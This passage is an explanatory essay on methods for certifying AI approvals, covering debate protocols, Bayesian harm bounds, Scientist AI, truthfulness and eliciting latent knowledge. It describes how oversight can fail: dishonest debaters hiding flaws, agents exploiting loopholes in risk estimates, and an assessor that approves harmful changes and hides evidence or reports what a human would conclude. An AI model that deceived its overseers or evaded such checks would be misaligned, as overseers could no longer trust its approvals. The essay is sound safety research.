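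The second reply is less convincing than the others. A dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one working plan, while a verifier has to consider every plan the system might try. The third reply is correct, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The approach looks most promising for narrow claims, such as the claim that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, one of the suggested early uses.

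The specification is also difficult to write because "harm" is hard to define formally. A system that searches hard for the best plan may exploit any gap between the definition and what people meant by it. If the hospital forgets to list "switching off backups" as a harm, even a perfect proof that a change causes none of the listed harms won't protect its backups.

### Letting AI systems argue before a judge

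Another approach is to have the AI systems themselves supply the grounds for approval. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed for AI safety in 2018, two AI systems take opposite sides and a human judges.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define what such a debate should achieve. Let debater A argue that a claim is true and debater B that it is false. For some numbers c above one half and s below one half:

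- Completeness: if the claim is true and A follows the honest strategy, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness: if the claim is false and B follows the honest strategy, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever A does.

This soundness is weaker than never accepting a false claim, but repeating the debate strengthens it. If s is 10 per cent, the majority verdict of three debates wrongly accepts a claim at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The definition also covers chosen inputs, because "whatever A does" includes every dishonest strategy, even one that uses unlimited computing time.

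The judge needs little knowledge. Suppose an AI system has drafted a long contract, and checking it properly would take thousands of human judgements. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step of the reasoning, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements needed stays fixed however long the full check would be. After training, people can trust an answer without making any judgements, as long as the opposing debater finds no flaw.

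A person must still be able, in principle, to check the whole argument given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. The guarantee also assumes that human judgement of the one disputed step is accurate, or at least right on average.

Another difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument with a flaw that is very hard to find. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which one system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims and another, the estimator, estimates how likely these are to be true. An honest prover can always win if it finds a stable way to break up the claim, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator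 can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable.

So the judge may fail to accept a true claim that has no stable argument, but this doesn't help a dishonest prover. That suits an assessor that may abstain. However, "on average" is much weaker than the hospital's requirement, which allows no false approvals.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. They prefer a single prover. The classic results on interactive proofs don't directly apply, because they concern computations with a precise mathematical definition, and nobody can define human judgement that way. Other researchers have proved that no efficient method can work for every computation that relies on human judgements. For example, if a conclusion depends on every one of a million judgements being correct,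 the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the computation is robust, meaning that its result would not change if a small fraction of the judgements were wrong. The verifier then only needs to make spot checks. If the prover answered falsely on more than 1 per cent of the judgements, 300 random checks will find at least one false answer with a probability of about 95 per cent, whether there are ten thousand judgements or ten million. The full method must also ensure that the prover asked the right questions and does not change its answers during the checks. To make this possible, the prover begins by sending a checksum, a short summary that commits it to its answers.

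Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural because human judgement is already prone to error, and that tasks can be made more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But robustness is doubtful for one of their own examples, a legal contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who use the same example, mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Spot checks would probably miss a single comma. Chen and colleagues also have a method that doesn't need robustness and uses only one human judgement or database query, but it requires the answers to follow a simple algebraic pattern.

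### Taking the most worrying credible theory seriously

Proofs and debates lead to a verdict on a claim. An assessor could instead estimate the probability that an action will do harm, and approve the action if it is low enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper limit on this probability that holds even though the assessor doesn't know which theory of the world is true.

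They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that person. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm would be safe but would give too much weight to far-fetched views. They therefore consider only theories that are reasonably probable given the evidence.

In the simplest version, each theory has a probability given the data, and predicts some chance of harm from the action. The assessor multiplies these two numbers for each theory and uses the harm prediction of the theory with the largest product. The argument that this is cautious enough is short:

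1. With enough independent data, the true theory becomes the most probable one.
2. The chosen theory has at least as large a product as the true theory.
3. Its probability is no higher than the true theory's, so its predicted chance of harm must be at least as high.

The first version gives no way to tell when there is enough data. A second version works from the start, even when the data come from changing conditions. A theory counts as credible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones. The assessor then uses the highest chance of harm that any credible theory predicts.

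| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is 3.8 per cent. If α is 0.1, only theories 1 and 2 are credible and the highest prediction is 1 per cent. If α is 0.05, theory 3 is also credible and the highest prediction is 20 per cent. If α is 0.01, all four theories are credible and the highest prediction is 90 per cent.

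For this limit to hold at all times with probability 1 − δ, α must be less than δ times the true theory's probability before any data came in. If the four theories began as equally likely and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0125. The assessor then has to consider all four theories, so if it accepts a 5 per cent risk of harm, it would refuse the action, although it would have approved the action based on the average prediction.

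The guarantee requires realizability, meaning that the true theory must be on the list. The list can be long, but each additional theory leaves less initial probability for the others. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and some theory that predicts disaster would often count as credible.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and an unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the game. When α was very small, the assessor rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the assessor rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as an assessor that used the average prediction.

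The game also shows why limiting the risk of each action isn't enough. If the assessor allows a 10 per cent risk each time, an agent that takes 25 actions at that risk has a 93 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

Several problems must be solved before anyone could use the bound in practice. An assessor can only approximate these probabilities, and the most worrying credible theory is hard to find. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to prevent the agent that proposes the actions from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. Their proof rules this out if the calculations are exact, but not if a neural network approximates them.

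### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world, including statements about what would happen if someone acted on its answers. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI that would produce such estimates.

Before training the predictor, its designers convert most of its training text into statements that somebody made a claim. "The drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that the drug is safe", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. This should make the predictor less likely to just repeat what people say. Training also never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so it has no incentive to steer events.

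When the predictor acts as a guardrail, it compares the risk of harm from an action or answer with the risk from abstaining. If the action adds too much risk, the system makes no prediction and can fall back on a safe alternative. This would help with the hospital's urgent security fixes, because a fix with a 2 per cent risk of harm might look too dangerous on its own, but not if leaving the flaw open carries a 3 per cent risk.

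Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The 2026 paper limits the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training scores (not the range of situations in the schema), and C is the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training increased this share at most a thousandfold, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

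These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because training never rewards dangerous behaviour. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a proof, and a trained neural network may share unexpected features with dangerous networks.

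Even if the argument works, it covers less than the hospital needs. The predictor is meant to give the probabilities that the data support, so it can honestly approve a harmful change if the data show no sign of danger. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or queries designed to fool the predictor. The hospital would therefore need separate protection against chosen changes. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with partly independent checks for similar reasons.

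An assessor that reports probabilities also needs users who can reasonably let its estimates guide their decisions, as total trust requires.

### What an AI system asserts and what it represents

The schema refers to what a method leads someone to believe, but the hospital's requirement refers only to approvals. What an AI system believes and what it approves can differ. Its "belief" could be either what it asserts or an internal state that represents how things are.

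Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it believes what it says. They recommend requiring truthfulness, because people can check a statement against the world without determining what the system believes. They also worry that requiring honesty would encourage "strategic delusion". If a system gains from saying something false, training might lead it to believe the falsehood, and it would then pass any test of honesty. A hospital assessor that came to believe every change was harmless would be honest when it approved a harmful one, but it would still violate a ban on false approvals.

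Perfect truthfulness is unachievable in practice, so Evans and colleagues propose banning negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would become stricter as systems improve. It is a sensible basis for deciding whether to blame a developer, but it gives less assurance to someone relying on an approval, because a harmful change could be approved without negligence.

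Someone also has to decide which statements were false. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that any mechanism for this will make errors, and that political interests might capture it. The hospital has an easier task than a general regulator because it can usually find out whether a change wiped its records, though a harm that nobody notices is much harder to deal with.

This is one reason internal states matter. The 2024 paper on the harm bound considers one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when someone records it. They make the same predictions until the records fail, so no amount of accurate data can separate them. An assessor that has learned the second theory might approve a change that does harm and hides the evidence.

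Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Developers want to train a system to report information that it may have but that they can't observe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites their distinction between a direct translator, which reports what the system represents internally, and a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence.

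Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee that the system is honest. In their example, developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If all the labels are right, the system would earn full marks either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. These strategies give different answers only for code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code.

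Friedl and colleagues prove two main results about this situation:

- If the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that does as well as possible will predict the engineer's verdict instead of answering honestly.
- If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that predicts the engineer's verdict, unless something other than performance favours the honest one.

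The second result shows that honesty is not guaranteed, but not that dishonesty is likely. It does not rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system share the same concepts, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice. They say that their results also apply to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design only partly solves the problem, because the predictor might represent things it cannot put into words.

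Even if the hospital's assessor were honest, it would need a rule for when to abstain. Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest if the system assigns it the highest probability. A system might give a 40 per cent chance that a change is harmless, 35 per cent that it does minor harm and 25 per cent that it does major harm. Its honest answer would be "harmless", although it puts the chance of harm at 60 per cent.

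Researchers have had some success in finding information that models do not report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained "quirky" models that sometimes give wrong answers, and found that a simple classifier could recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity. This shows that models can contain correct answers they don't give, but the researchers already knew those answers, whereas an overseer would want to use the method when nobody knows them.

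Models' reports of their own uncertainty have also become more informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then tested how much of this could be learned by asking for a single probability. For the best models, that one answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the inferred belief, but for weak models it had much less. However, because the paper inferred the beliefs from the models' responses, a model that consistently concealed something could have done equally well.

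The hospital can ban false approvals without determining what its assessor believes, but evidence about the assessor's internal states would help the hospital decide what to do after a false approval. If the assessor had no information about the danger, it needs better data or should abstain more often. If it represented the danger internally and approved the change anyway, more data may not help, and the developers would have to change how they train it.
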